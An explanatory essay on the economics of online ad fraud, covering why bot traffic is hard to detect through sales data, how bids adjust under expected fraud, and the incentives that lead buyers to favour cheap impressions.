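Removing bad websites from the list of places an ad can run is one of the cheapest checks on ads. It also avoids the main drawback of strictness, which is losing real customers. An extra step at checkout can lose a sale, but removing a bad website inconveniences nobody who was going to buy anything. McKenzie's reasoning applies well to filters, which do block real people, but it isn't a reason for advertisers to avoid looking at the sites where their ads run.

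Regulation, contracts and the card brands' rules also determine who bears each card fraud loss, passing it mostly automatically from the cardholder to the bank and often on to the merchant. The Federal Reserve could therefore report that merchants absorbed 49.9% of debit card fraud losses in 2023, issuers 28.3% and cardholders 21.8%. Because merchants bear about half of the losses and also decide how much verification to require at checkout, they have a reason to strike roughly the right balance between preventing fraud and burdening customers.

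Most card fraud eventually produces a complaint, with an amount and a date, because cardholders can see a strange charge on their statement and report it. Those complaints provide the numbers needed to weigh the cost of fraud against the cost of preventing it. When a bot loads an ad, there is no cardholder to complain, so the advertiser can't make that comparison without some other sign that the money has gone.

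## Why the losses did not show up in sales

The effect of an ad is tiny compared with the normal variation in what people buy. If a fifth of an advertiser's ads never reach anyone, it should sell less than it expected, but the shortfall is hard to distinguish from that variation. Many large advertisers can't tell whether a campaign made money at all, let alone whether bots saw part of it.

### Twenty-five experiments

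The best evidence for this comes from Lewis and Rao's *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013). They analysed 25 experiments that large American retailers and financial firms ran with Yahoo between 2007 and 2011, using $2.8 million of display ads. Each experiment randomly divided people into a group that could see the ads and a control group that couldn't. Lewis and Rao compared what the two groups bought from the retailers, including in physical shops, and how many new accounts they opened with the financial firms.

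Few advertisers have ever had such good data. The median campaign cost $75,000 and reached more than a million people. Yet the median confidence interval for the return on the ads was about 100 percentage points wide. The return is the profit from extra sales minus the cost of the ads, as a percentage of that cost. A campaign that seemed to break even, with a return of 0%, might have lost half its cost or made a profit of half its cost.

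Only three of the 25 experiments were precise enough to reliably distinguish a 50% return from a 0% return. One of the three was for a retailer that spent 39 cents per person, well above usual, which made the effect easier to see. None of the experiments could reliably distinguish a 10% return from 0%. To do so, the most precise experiment would have needed seven times as many people, and the median retail experiment 61 times as many.

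### Looking for 35 cents

Lewis and Rao use a typical campaign to explain the difficulty, based on the median figures from the 19 retail experiments. The ads cost 14 cents per person over two weeks, and the retailer makes 50 cents of gross profit on each dollar of sales. To earn a 25% return, the ads must bring in 17.5 cents of gross profit per person, which takes 35 cents of extra sales.

The average person spends $7 at this retailer during the two weeks, so an extra 35 cents is a 5% increase, a very good result for an ad campaign. But the standard deviation of spending is $75, because most people buy nothing in any two weeks and a few spend hundreds of dollars. If a handful of big spenders end up in one group by chance, they can hide the effect or create a false one.

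If *d* is the difference in average sales between the two groups, *σ* the standard deviation and *N* the number of people in each group, then

*t* = (*d* / *σ*) × √(*N* / 2)

The *t* value is the difference divided by its standard error, the typical size of a difference that arises by chance. Lewis and Rao treat an expected *t* of 3 as reliable because it gives a 91% chance of detecting a real effect. With a million people in each group, the expected *t* for the 35-cent difference is 3.3. With 100,000 in each group it is 1.04, and the experiment would miss this very profitable campaign about three times out of four.

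### Taking away a fifth of the ads

Lewis and Rao's formula can easily be extended to fraud, although they did not do this themselves. Suppose their typical campaign would have raised sales by 35 cents per person if every ad had reached someone, but 20% of the ads went to bots. If the effect shrinks in proportion, sales rise by only 28 cents per person. Half of that is profit, and those 14 cents exactly match what the ads cost, so fraud has eliminated the whole return.

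To notice this, the advertiser has to tell a gain of 28 cents from one of 35 cents. Rearranging the formula for a difference of 7 cents and a *t* of 3 gives

*N* = 2 × (3 × 75 / 0.07)² ≈ 20.7 million people in each group

Detecting a difference a fifth as large as the full 35 cents takes 25 times as many people, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. The test's two groups together would contain about an eighth of the US population. Showing ads to one of them would cost $2.9 million, slightly more than all 25 of the original experiments combined.

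| Share of ads that reach nobody | Sales lost per person | Return on the campaign | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.35 | -100% | 827,000 |
| 20% | $0.07 | 0% | 20.7 million |
| 10% | $0.035 | 12.5% | 82.7 million |
| 0.1% | $0.00035 | 24.9% | 827 billion |

The last row uses the invalid traffic rate that ANA recorded in mid-2026. Detecting a loss of that size through sales would require about a hundred times the world's population in each group, though a loss that small hardly matters.

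The calculation probably understates how hard the lost sales were to detect. It assumes that losing a fifth of the ads loses a fifth of the extra sales, but the tenth ad a person sees usually adds less to sales than the first. Lewis and Rao assume such diminishing returns in their own model. If they are right, the loss in sales would be less than 7 cents and harder to find.

Better statistics help a little. Accounting for each customer's past purchases can remove up to about half of the variance, which would cut the 20.7 million to about 10.3 million. Tracking sales for longer often makes the estimate worse, because the effect of the ads fades while ordinary purchases keep adding noise. Lewis and Rao show that another week of sales improves the estimate only if that week's effect is at least half the average of the weeks before it.

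A very large advertiser could still reach enough people for an experiment. The average participant in ANA's 2023 study spent nearly $6 million, which at 14 cents per person would show a two-week campaign to about 42 million people. Such a company could have run most of its advertising as a single experiment. But it couldn't have told from a disappointing result whether the ads were dull, a competitor had cut its prices, or a fifth of the budget had gone to bots. It would also have needed to know in advance what a campaign without fraud would earn.

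Testing one supplier at a time would be more informative. If all of a supplier's traffic is fake, its ads sell nothing, and the advertiser only has to detect that the whole 35 cents is missing. That test needs 827,000 people in each group and about $116,000 of ads, which is feasible for a big exchange but not for a single website. The average participant's budget, spread over the median of 44,000 sites, came to roughly $130 per site, enough to reach fewer than a thousand people. An advertiser could never tell from sales figures whether one of those sites was worthless, although a person could often tell by looking at it for two minutes.

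### People who would have bought anyway

Most firms can't or don't run experiments on their ads, according to the 2020 review by Gordon and colleagues. Many instead compare people who saw an ad with people who didn't. In 2008 the president of comScore, a large supplier of web audience data, called this method straightforward and used it to report improvements of up to 300%.

Advertisers aim their ads at likely buyers, who buy more whether or not they see the ad. Lewis and Rao give the example of an ad that costs half a cent and a product that earns $30 per sale. The ad breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000 to buy. They calculate that if the people who see the ad were already 10% likelier to buy, this difference is 600 times as large as the ad's effect. That is correct if 10% means ten percentage points, say 15% instead of 5%. If it means a tenth, 5.5% instead of 5%, the difference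 is 30 times as large as the effect, which is still enough to ruin a comparison between people who saw the ad and people who didn't.

Even without targeting, people who see ads differ from people who don't, because they have to be online to see them. *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015) describes a one-day campaign on Yahoo's home page. Among people who saw the ad, searches related to the brand roughly doubled that day. But searches rose almost as much in the control group, who had seen an unrelated ad. People who are more active online on a given day do more of everything there, including searching for brands. The ad itself increased searches by 5.1%.

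Comparing people who saw ads with people who didn't can also make effective ads look harmful. In an experiment with 1.6 million customers of a North American retailer, Lewis and Reiley temporarily ignored their control group and made this comparison. The ads appeared to reduce sales by three times the increase estimated from the experiment. Heavy users of Yahoo saw more ads but tended to buy less from this retailer.

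More data about each person doesn't solve the problem. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) took 663 large experiments on Facebook and tried to reproduce the results without the control groups, using more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. For outcomes such as purchases, the median true increase was 5%, but the two methods tested gave medians of 24% and 64%. Fraud that removed a fifth of a 5% effect would lower it by one percentage point, which is too small to detect given even the better method's 19-point error. Lewis and Rao call this kind of bias "a crippling concern" in the published version of their study, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015).

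### How bots make a campaign look better

Because sales are so hard to interpret, advertisers rely on proxy metrics, which are easy to count and are supposed to correlate with sales. Clicks are the most familiar. Others include ads that came into view, videos that played to the end, and sales that software credits to a particular ad. Bots can score very well on most of these measures even though they can't become customers.

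In an invented example, a campaign of 100,000 ads costs $500. Lewis and colleagues give 0.2% as a typical click rate for display ads, so if every ad reaches a person, the advertiser gets 200 clicks at $2.50 each. If 20,000 of the ads instead go to bots that click 1% of the time, the bots produce 200 clicks and people produce 160. The advertiser then sees 360 clicks at $1.39 each, which is 80% more clicks for the same money, even though a fifth fewer ads reached people.

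If an advertiser switched from a fraudulent supplier to an honest one, its clicks would fall and its cost per click would rise. Any improvement in sales would probably be too small to notice, so the employee who made the switch would have worse figures to report.

Many buying systems learn which ads and placements get the most clicks and automatically move money towards them. Lewis and colleagues consider this a clearly useful application of click rates, because within one firm's campaigns a higher rate should usually be better. Bots break that assumption, and unless something else filters them out, these systems will send more of the budget to whoever fakes clicks best.

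Fraudsters design their bots around what advertisers check. Methbot, a data-centre ring indicted in 2018, rented more than 1,900 servers (Euronews, 2018). Its programs played videos because, according to the prosecutors' account in Gizmodo, advertisers often wouldn't pay for a video ad unless the user had watched a substantial part of it. Fraudsters could learn what to imitate from this rule, which was meant to protect advertisers. Methbot's operator, Aleksandr Zhukov, later received a ten-year sentence for stealing more than $7 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

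Paying for sales instead of clicks is safer, but the advertiser still has to work out which ad caused a sale. A common rule credits the last ad the customer clicked, even if the customer would have bought anyway. eBay found that this was often true of customers who clicked its search ads. Lewis and colleagues describe another rule, which gives 40% of the credit to the first ad the buyer viewed, 40% to the last and 20% to those in between. Under that rule, a hidden ad on a real customer's infected computer could receive 40% of the credit for a purchase it had nothing to do with. Gordon and colleagues note that fraudsters can also feed false information directly into the systems that track sales.

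### Easier cases and cheaper tests

Some advertisers can see the effect of their ads much more clearly. A company with one new product and no other marketing may sell almost nothing until its ads appear, so it has few other sales to hide the effect. Lewis and Rao say their results don't necessarily apply to small firms, new products or direct-response television, where an ad asks viewers to order immediately. They add that large advertisers using standard formats, like the ones they studied, account for the vast majority of ad spending.

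Experiments have also become cheaper. In early ones, advertisers often had to buy ads for a charity to show the control group. Google's "ghost ads" method instead records when someone in the control group would have seen the ad and gives the space to the next advertiser in line. Gordon and colleagues report that this cut the cost of experiments about tenfold. According to Google's *Strengthen media measurement and ROI clarity with incrementality testing improvements* (2025), a test that might once have cost over $100,000 can now cost $5,000.

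These cheaper tests can show whether many campaigns work, but they are too imprecise to detect a moderate amount of fraud. Google's *About Bayesian methodology in Conversion Lift* explains that the tests gain precision by drawing on results from past campaigns. In its example of a successful test, the ads increased sales or other customer actions by 10%, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 5% and 15%. If bots had taken a fifth of the ads, the increase would have been 8%, well within that range. Google also reports a result only when it is more than 50% certain that the ads had a positive effect, so an advertiser whose ads did nothing may never see a figure.

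Another approach is to run experiments on some campaigns and use them to predict the results of the rest. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023, revised April 2026) used 2,226 results from experiments at Meta to train a model that predicts the sales ads caused, based on easily counted figures such as sales after a click. The model's predictions explained 88% of the variation between campaigns. Taken at face value, the click-based figures explained only 19% and overstated the effect of ads by a third on average.

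This is a large improvement, and Amazon already uses a version of the method. For unfamiliar advertisers, however, the 88% falls to 72%. The method also assumes that the relationship between the counted figures and real sales stays the same, but fraudsters would change it if they learned to fake those figures. The researchers warn that their results may not hold on other platforms, and Meta's own apps are very different from an open market with tens of thousands of websites.

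Advertisers that don't want to rely on a seller's measurements of its own ads can now run their own tests. In 2026 Google made its free GeoX tool generally available. It compares regions that see ads with regions that don't, and it works for ads on any company's platform. But *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) still gives cost as the reason advertisers won't test every campaign, and privacy rules have made some tests less informative. Shekhar and Howard (2026) prove in *Privacy-Robust Incrementality Measurement for Advertising Systems under Signal Loss* that when these rules remove enough data, no method can reliably determine whether the ads worked.

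### Why wasteful advertisers survived

Competition normally limits waste. A factory that pays 20% too much for steel will have higher costs than its rivals, and will either find the problem or lose business. Lewis and Rao argue that advertising lacks this "selective pressure" because firms get little reliable information about what their ads achieve. Two similar companies can hold opposite beliefs about advertising for years without finding out which of them is wrong.

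Lewis and Rao looked for signs that firms do not know how much to spend on advertising in industries where a few similar firms dominate. Among online stockbrokers with the same gross margin, E*Trade spent 12.63% of its revenue on advertising and Scottrade 8.45%, while TD Ameritrade's share was about a seventh of E*Trade's. Such differences are what one would expect if nobody knew the right amount to spend, but Lewis and Rao say the evidence is not conclusive, and the firms may have had good reasons to follow different strategies.

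The same reasoning applies to fraud. Most major firms spend less than 5% of their revenue on advertising, so losing a fifth of that budget costs them less than 1% of revenue. For a company that keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, this could still be nearly a tenth of its profit, and a rival that avoided the loss would gain an advantage. Companies therefore have some incentive to stop fraud, but a weak one. They also lack a signal that shows where the money went. A company's accounts show what it spent on ads and what it sold, and both figures can look normal while bots take a fifth of the budget.

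## What happens to bids when everyone expects fraud

An advertiser that can't find fraud in its accounts may still be able to protect itself by bidding less. If one click in five is fake, the average click is worth a fifth less, and a buyer who expects this can pay a fifth less and lose nothing. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, made this argument at Stanford in March 2006, after an audience member asked whether click fraud had an economic solution as well as a technical one.

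Schmidt told the audience to imagine that click fraud was rampant and Google did nothing about it. Advertisers would eventually realise that they were getting bad clicks and would be willing to pay less. The system would correct itself, he said, so "there is a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen". A blogger published parts of the answer that July, and they caused an outcry. Ghosemajumder (2006) replied for Google in *"Let click fraud happen"?* that the case was hypothetical and that Google tries to detect every invalid click. The transcript in Search Engine Watch's *Google: No, We Don't Let Click Fraud Happen* supports this, as Schmidt went on to call click fraud a bad thing that Google tries to eliminate, partly because it causes problems "before the advertiser sees it".

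### Eighty real clicks and twenty fakes

In *Click Fraud*, Wilbur and Zhu built a model to work out when Schmidt's argument holds. Two advertisers bid for one ad slot on a search engine, which also places the ad on other websites and pays them for clicks. The higher bidder wins and pays the loser's bid for each click. There are *n* real clicks and *r* fake ones, which some of the websites generate to raise their income. Both advertisers know *r*.

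In this kind of auction, a bid decides who wins but not what the winner pays, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what a click is worth. If all the real clicks together are worth *V* to an advertiser, it bids *V*/*n* per click when there is no fraud and *V*/(*n* + *r*) when there is. Its bid therefore falls by the fraction

*r* / (*n* + *r*)

which is simply the share of clicks that are fake.

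Suppose 80 clicks are real and 20 are fake. Each real click is worth $1.25 to the winning bidder and $1 to the runner-up. For simplicity, assume the search engine passes all the money on to the websites.

| | No fraud | 20 fake clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Price per click | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| Clicks the winner pays for | 80 | 100 |
| Winner's spending | $80 | $80 |
| Winner's profit | $20 | $20 |
| Income of honest websites | $80 | $64 |
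| Income of the fraudster | $0 | $16 |

The advertiser spends the same amount, reaches the same 80 people and makes the same profit. The whole $16 comes from honest publishers, who now get 80 cents for a click that used to earn them $1. The search engine's revenue doesn't change either, although Wilbur and Zhu note that its profit may fall if it has to pay more to outside websites. That would happen if many of the real clicks were on its own search page, where it keeps all the money.

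The same arithmetic works for impressions. An advertiser willing to pay $5 to show an ad to a thousand people should bid $4 per thousand impressions if it expects a fifth of them to be fake. So even if 20% of ad spending goes to bots, advertisers haven't necessarily lost 20% of their money. The retailer in the earlier example, whose 25% return vanished when a fifth of its ads went to bots, would earn 25% again if the price of those ads also fell by a fifth.

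An advertiser facing average, predictable fraud can therefore rationally tolerate fraud in the market as a whole. If someone removed all 20 fake clicks, the price would return to $1 and the advertiser would still pay $80 for 80 real clicks, so any money it had contributed to the clean-up would be wasted.

An advertiser still has a reason to avoid fake clicks in its own campaigns. If it alone could refuse the 20 fakes while the price stayed at 80 cents, it would pay only $64 for the 80 real clicks. Once its rivals could do the same, competition would push the price back up to $1. This helps explain why advertisers bought filters for themselves but did little to clean up the market.

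### When nobody knows how much fraud to expect

Wilbur and Zhu consider it more realistic that advertisers don't know how many fake clicks they will get. In that case, an advertiser can protect itself by setting a budget, which limits the number of clicks it will pay for. When the winner's budget runs out, the runner-up takes over the slot and pays nothing, because the model has no third bidder.

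In an invented case, there are no fakes three times out of four and 80 the rest of the time. The average is still 20, but by their equations the result now depends on how closely matched the advertisers are.

If a real click is worth $1 to both advertisers, the winner makes too little profit to risk paying for 160 clicks, half of them fake, so it sets its budget at 80 clicks. Both advertisers bid 75 cents, less than the 80 cents they would bid if they knew to expect 20 fakes, because losing the auction now brings a one-in-four chance of getting 40 real clicks for free. The search engine's revenue falls from $80 to $60, and each advertiser makes an average profit of $10, where competition had previously left them nothing. The fall in revenue is probably smaller in practice, since a real search engine usually has other bidders waiting.

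Now suppose a real click is worth $2 to the winner and $1 to the runner-up. Even when half the clicks are fake, the average click is worth $1 to the winner, so it never limits its budget. The runner-up bids 87.5 cents instead of 80 because, if it won, it would stop paying after 80 clicks. The winner pays this higher price for every click, which comes to $70 when there are no fakes and $140 when there are 80. Its average profit falls from $80 to $72.50, and the search engine makes $7.50 more on average than it would with no fraud.

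A search engine interested only in revenue would therefore fight fraud hard where bidders value the slot about equally, as they often do for general search terms. It would fight less hard where one bidder values the slot much more than anyone else, as a company does when people search for its name. Wilbur and Zhu recommend an independent auditor for this reason, like the one that checked newspapers' circulation. In *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets*, Mungamuru and Weis (2008) concluded, more reassuringly, that ad networks do have an incentive to fight fraud aggressively.

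Limiting the budget also exposes an advertiser to another kind of fraud, in which a competitor clicks on its ads until the budget runs out and then takes over the slot. In Wilbur and Zhu's model, this isn't worth doing if everyone knows how many fake clicks the websites will generate, because the winning bidder sets a large enough budget. When the number is uncertain, no budget protects the winner well against both kinds of fraud. A small budget protects it from the websites' fake clicks but is easier for a competitor to use up, and a large one does the opposite.

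### Who pays when the average is wrong

A market price can reflect only the fraud that bidders expect on average, but actual rates vary widely. ANA (2016) and the fraud detection firm White Ops measured bots in the campaigns of 49 advertisers over two months in 2015 and found that the share of bots ranged from 3% to 37%.

Suppose a real click is worth $1, and two advertisers at these extremes each buy 100 clicks at 80 cents, a price that assumes 20% are fake. The one with 3% fakes gets 97 real clicks at about 82 cents each. The one with 37% gets 63 at $1.27 each and loses $17. It could cut its bid to 63 cents, but then it would lose the auction to advertisers with less fraud. A 2006 reader comment on Battelle Media's *Too Clever By 14%*, a blog post that called click fraud a tax on advertisers, made the same objection to Schmidt's argument. The commenter argued that if fraudsters target only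 one or two advertisers, those advertisers can't lower their bids without losing their position on the page.

Lower prices can also drive out websites that supply real clicks. Suppose the websites that supply 20 of the 80 real clicks close because they can't cover their costs at 80 cents. That leaves 60 real clicks and 20 fake ones, so the price falls to 75 cents, and more websites may close. Economists call this adverse selection: buyers who can't tell good from bad offer an average price, and the sellers of good things leave. This hurts the winning advertiser too, because although it still pays a fair price for what it gets, it reaches only 60 people, and its profit falls from $20 to $15.

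A shared price also encourages fraud. If a small site supplies one of the 80 real clicks and adds one fake, the price per click falls from $1 to 98.8 cents. The site earns $1.98 instead of $1, and the other sites lose 98 cents between them. Wilbur and Zhu suggest letting advertisers bid separately for each website, so that a site's fakes would lower its own price.

According to *An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence* (Chen, Kumar and Ray, 2026), advertisers generally can't do this in ad networks, which choose the websites for them. Real-time bidding should make it easier, because each bid request includes the address of the page. But a fraudster can send a false address. If buyers notice poor results from fake space sold under a newspaper's name, they may pay less for the newspaper's real space.

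### Do bids really fall?

Schmidt's argument depends on advertisers realising that they are getting bad clicks. They need to know roughly what an average click or impression is worth, though they don't need to identify each fake. They can rarely work out that value from sales figures, and click rates can mislead them.

Some buyers did adjust their bids. Another commenter on Battelle Media ran search advertising for a division of a large company and bid about a fifth as much for ads on Google's partner websites as for the same keyword on Google itself.

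AppNexus, the exchange later renamed Xandr, provides better evidence. In June 2015 it began screening out invalid traffic, requiring sellers to identify their websites and promising advertisers refunds for bad impressions. Its chief executive, Brian O'Kelley, expected much the same result as Wilbur and Zhu's simplest model predicts. He said in AdExchanger's *AppNexus Details How It Is Policing Ad Fraud And Domain Masking* that buyers might spend $1,000 on 60% of the old ad space instead of all of it, but "the $1,000 is still going to get spent".

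Sales on AppNexus's exchange fell from 260 billion impressions in January 2015 to about 20 billion in September, while total spending stayed about the same, according to AdExchanger's *6 Months After Fraud Cleanup, AppNexus Describes Impact On Its Exchange*. The average price rose from under 20 cents per thousand impressions that summer to $1.60 in December. That rise overstates the discount for fraud, because many of the missing impressions were duplicates from middlemen reselling the same slot several times before anyone saw an ad. MediaPost's *AppNexus* reported that the company's chief data scientist also attributed the December price partly to holiday demand.

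The small amount buyers spent on the bad traffic is better evidence of whether they discounted it. O'Kelley had called 40% a conservative estimate of the share of impressions that were non-human or broke the exchange's rules, but he said in AdExchanger's *A New AppNexus?* that only 3% of spending had gone to the impressions that left the exchange. Buyers must have been either avoiding most of this traffic or paying very little for it. Some of it cost as little as three cents per thousand impressions, and MediaPost's *Cleaning Up Ad Fraud* argues that people who bought it generally knew why it was so cheap. AppNexus had also found in experiments that the price of an impression fell by half to three quarters if the exchange didn't mark it as valid, according to AdExchanger's *Under Pressure From Buyers, Fraud-Plagued AppNexus Girds For Battle*. The same article describes less sophisticated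 buyers who kept buying the bad traffic.

Early in the clean-up, AppNexus said that good publishers were earning 29% to 47% more per thousand impressions. That fits the idea that honest publishers had been paying for the fraud. In the simple model, removing fakes that made up 22% to 32% of impressions would produce an increase of that size. But if only 3% of spending had gone to the bad impressions, moving that money to the remaining sellers would raise their income by about 3% on average. Most of the increase must then have had other causes, perhaps the removal of middlemen who had been taking a cut.

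Buyers find it much harder to lower their bids to account for fraud when it looks like good traffic. In the 2015 bot study, display ads costing more than $10 per thousand impressions had 39% more bots than cheaper ones, and video ads costing more than $15 had 173% more. Fraudsters prefer to imitate expensive ad space. The price of that space may still include some discount for fraud, since it might have been even higher without bots, but an advertiser can't assume that paying more will get it fewer bots.

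Bidders can also be slow to respond to changes they know about. In *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023) studied an exchange that announced in advance that winners would start paying their own bids instead of the runner-up's. Every bidder should then have bid less. In a sample of long-running ads, bids fell by only about 5% on average, and three months later they were still too high for about three quarters of the ads. Prices on the website they studied nevertheless returned to their old level after about five weeks, so other bidders, or the same ones with newer ads, must have adjusted.

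Many advertisers don't react to public evidence of waste either. In 2013 eBay revealed that ads shown to people searching for its name brought in almost no extra visitors, since its website already appeared in the free results. It stopped buying them, saving more than $50 million a year, and the business press covered the story widely. *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices* (Rao and Simonov, 2018) examined five years of bidding on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Among firms in eBay's position, with no competitors regularly advertising on their names, only 11% stopped buying such ads in response. Most of these firms had changed their advertising sharply at least once, so they had the data to estimate what the ads were worth. Those with the weakest results were no more likely than the others to cut back afterwards.

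## The pressure to buy cheap reach

Buying cheap ads can make a media buyer look good even when the ads are a bad deal for the advertiser. The investigations firm Kroll interviewed people across the industry for the ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023). Many said that buyers mainly sought the most impressions for each dollar, and that agencies' performance payments often depended on how much they saved the client. One agency consultant would drop an exchange that was 20% more expensive than others because there was no way to tell what the extra money bought.

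### What makes a buyer look good

Kroll's sources said that buyers seem successful as long as they stay within budget and meet their targets. That standard doesn't strictly require them to spend the whole budget, but a team with money left over may well worry about getting less next year.

Companies also plan their spending by comparison. Brand managers at Procter & Gamble, the world's biggest advertiser, once based their plans for the next year on how spending in their product category had changed from a year earlier. The chief executive, Jon Moeller, told them this wasn't helpful, according to AdExchanger's *P&G Is Slashing Marketing Spend*. He wanted each brand to set a target for reach first, then work out how much advertising it needed. Reach is the number of different people reported to have seen a campaign. It is a more sensible starting point than a rival's budget, but only if the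 people are real. A bot that shows a new ID on every visit can count as a new person each time.

ANA asked its members to rate the importance of measures in automated buying from 1 to 5. Reach scored 4.17 and CPM 4.10, while extra sales caused by the ads scored 3.73. These ratings only weakly support ANA's conclusion that marketers chase cheap reach, because return on ad spend scored 4.06, almost the same as CPM, and invalid traffic scored 4.19, slightly above both reach and CPM. The members' practices are stronger evidence. Only 46% tracked how many websites a typical campaign used, and before ANA published its first results in June 2023, just 8% tracked how much of their advertising ran on made-for-advertising sites.

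The pressure on price is especially strong when a company chooses an agency. An older Digiday article, *When it comes to agencies, brands care more about cost than transparency*, describes the contest for GlaxoSmithKline's $1.7 billion account, in which the drug company asked agencies to guarantee media prices in advance. An executive on one of the pitch teams said the six months of talks began with questions about transparency and ended with the procurement department looking at savings. GlaxoSmithKline said it had also considered strategy and talent, among other things. The consultancy Ebiquity ran 100 such contests in one year, and cost was the most important criterion in 54% of them. Digiday warned that agencies might meet their price guarantees with cheap impressions that nobody saw.

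*Acceleration of Principal Media* (2024), another ANA report, found that many marketers still press their agencies to drive media costs down. Price is attractive partly because it is much easier to measure than results. Volkswagen turned down one agency's offer to be paid by the number of cars sold.

### When $2 costs more than $4

Suppose supplier A charges a CPM of $2 and 60% of its impressions are fake, while supplier B charges $4 and 5% are fake. The cost of a thousand real impressions is the CPM divided by the share of impressions that are real. That comes to $5 for A ($2 / 0.40) and $4.21 for B ($4 / 0.95).

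A buyer with $10,000 to spend would get the following.

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| CPM | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Impressions in the report | 5,000,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Real impressions | 2,000,000 | 2,375,000 |
| Cost of a thousand real impressions | $5.00 | $4.21 |

B delivers 19% more real impressions than A for the same money, but its report shows half as many impressions in total, so each one looks twice as expensive. An employee with a savings target would choose A.

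A low price isn't always a bad sign. A would be the better buy if fewer than 52.5% of its impressions were fake, so the buyer needs a decent estimate of the fraud rate to choose correctly. If bidders had fully discounted A for its fraud, its CPM would be about $1.68.

ANA found a similar pattern among real advertisers in the second quarter of 2026. The weaker half of its participants paid an average CPM of $6.55, against $7.90 for the better half. But a thousand good impressions, meaning ones that counted towards TrueAdSpend, cost the weaker half $13.80 and the better half $11.94. According to ANA, the main reason was that the weaker half spent 22.7% of its money on ads that the software couldn't measure, compared with 10.4% for the better half. Detected fraud explained little of the difference.

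However, ANA reported that the weaker half had paid more one quarter earlier, both per thousand impressions ($7.40 against $5.45) and per thousand good ones ($19.04 against $7.46). Adweek's *Only One-Third of Every Programmatic Dollar Reaches End-User, ANA Report Finds* (2023) noted that the 2023 study found no correlation between price and quality. In that study, private deals covering more than 500 websites cost $5.52 per thousand impressions, twice the open-market price. Yet 19.8% of their impressions were on made-for-advertising sites, not much better than the open market's 26.8%, and they had slightly more invalid traffic.

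### Are there enough real people?

Augustine Fou, a consultant and researcher who builds fraud detection software, thinks better targets alone wouldn't solve the problem. In MarTech's *Is there any incentive to crack down on programmatic ad fraud?*, he argues that advertisers want more impressions than people can supply. Most people visit a few sites repeatedly, so obscure sites have very little human traffic to sell. When advertisers ask for hundreds of billions of impressions, fake sites use bots to generate them.

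This is an expert's opinion, and the volumes that individual advertisers buy don't look impossible. The 21 advertisers in ANA's 2023 study bought 35 billion impressions in about five months, an average of 1.7 billion each. That is about five for every person in the United States. Even 100 billion impressions over a year would be less than one per person per day. Fou's argument works better for narrow audiences. If a truck maker aimed 1.7 billion impressions at two million likely buyers, each buyer would have to see more than 800 ads on average.

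Some large advertisers have also sharply cut the number of sites they advertise on and still found enough ad space. In 2018 General Motors discovered that its ads had run on more than 800,000 websites and other online properties. It tried lists of 15,000 and 4,000, and neither worsened its results on the performance measures it had chosen beforehand, according to the ANA. JPMorgan Chase had made a similar cut a year earlier.

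These tests show that a big advertiser doesn't need hundreds of thousands of sites, but not that it can buy the same volume without fraud. About 28,000 properties had carried 99% of General Motors' impressions, so most of the sites it dropped had supplied almost nothing. Bots can also visit the sites that remain on a list. Only 500 sites received 98% of the money that ANA's participants spent on made-for-advertising sites, so obscure sites weren't the main source of that well-documented kind of waste.

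The tests also can't show what would happen if every advertiser cut its list at the same time. Advertisers would all bid for the same readers on the same sites, and prices would rise. Fou's claim is more convincing as a claim about price. One advertiser can buy billions of real impressions, but all advertisers together probably can't replace every fake impression with a real one at today's prices.

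### Cleaning up alone

Suppose one advertiser moves its money from supplier A to supplier B. It gets more real impressions, but its reports show half as many impressions at twice the price each. Competitors who still buy from A appear more efficient. A sells the ad space to another buyer, so the market hardly changes.

Several people in the industry have described how removing fraud can hurt the companies that do it. Shechter argues in *Advertisers May Unknowingly Add To The Industry's Fraud Problem* that advertisers base their targets on a market full of fraud. A buying platform that removes fake traffic therefore sees its average CPM rise until clients start to leave, and it may be tempted to mix some questionable traffic back in. John Battelle, who led an IAB task force on fake traffic, said in Digiday's *The perverse incentives that underpin ad fraud* that buyers had privately told him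 their campaigns performed worse when they cut out fraud. O'Hara describes in *Fraud And Programmatic RTB* a technology company that was surprised by how few buying platforms adopted its anti-fraud tools, and points out that the tools could have cost some platforms half their revenue.

None of these accounts comes with data, and Shechter runs the detection firm Fraudlogix. The accounts are plausible because bots can inflate click rates, but they don't show how large the penalty for cleaning up usually is.

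ANA's 2023 figures allow a rough estimate of how much avoiding made-for-advertising sites would have raised an advertiser's CPM. These sites supplied 21% of impressions, and their ads cost 25% less than ads elsewhere. If an advertiser with that mix had dropped them all and spent the money on other sites at the usual price, its CPM would have risen by a little under 6% and its impressions would have fallen by about 5%. The participant with the largest share of spending on such sites spent 42% of its money there, and its CPM would have risen by about 14%. A buyer with a savings target might not want to report these increases, but they are much smaller than the doubling in price in the two-supplier example.

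An advertiser that switches from cheap, poor-quality impressions to better ones gets more for its money straight away, though a higher CPM can make its reports look worse. In many other collective problems, whoever acts first makes a sacrifice for everyone else, as when a fisherman earns less by catching less to protect the stock. The advertiser can fix its reports on its own by judging buyers on the cost of a thousand good impressions instead of on CPM. ANA says Kimberly-Clark used its measures to cut that cost by 31.4% without paying a higher CPM. ANA chose to publicise this case, so it may not be typical, but it shows that buying better impressions doesn't always raise CPM.

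As with filters, the advantage of switching to B shrinks as rivals do the same. If their demand pushes B's CPM above $4.75, A again becomes the cheaper source of real impressions, despite its bots.

### Acting together

Agreeing on what counts as bad ad space could make it less awkward for advertisers to stop buying it. In 2023 the ANA and three other trade bodies published a shared definition of made-for-advertising sites. The signs include ads taking up 30% or more of a desktop page, ads that refresh rapidly, and visitors who mostly arrive through paid links. Each advertiser could still decide whether to buy space on these sites. GroupM, one of the largest media-buying agencies, introduced protections against them.

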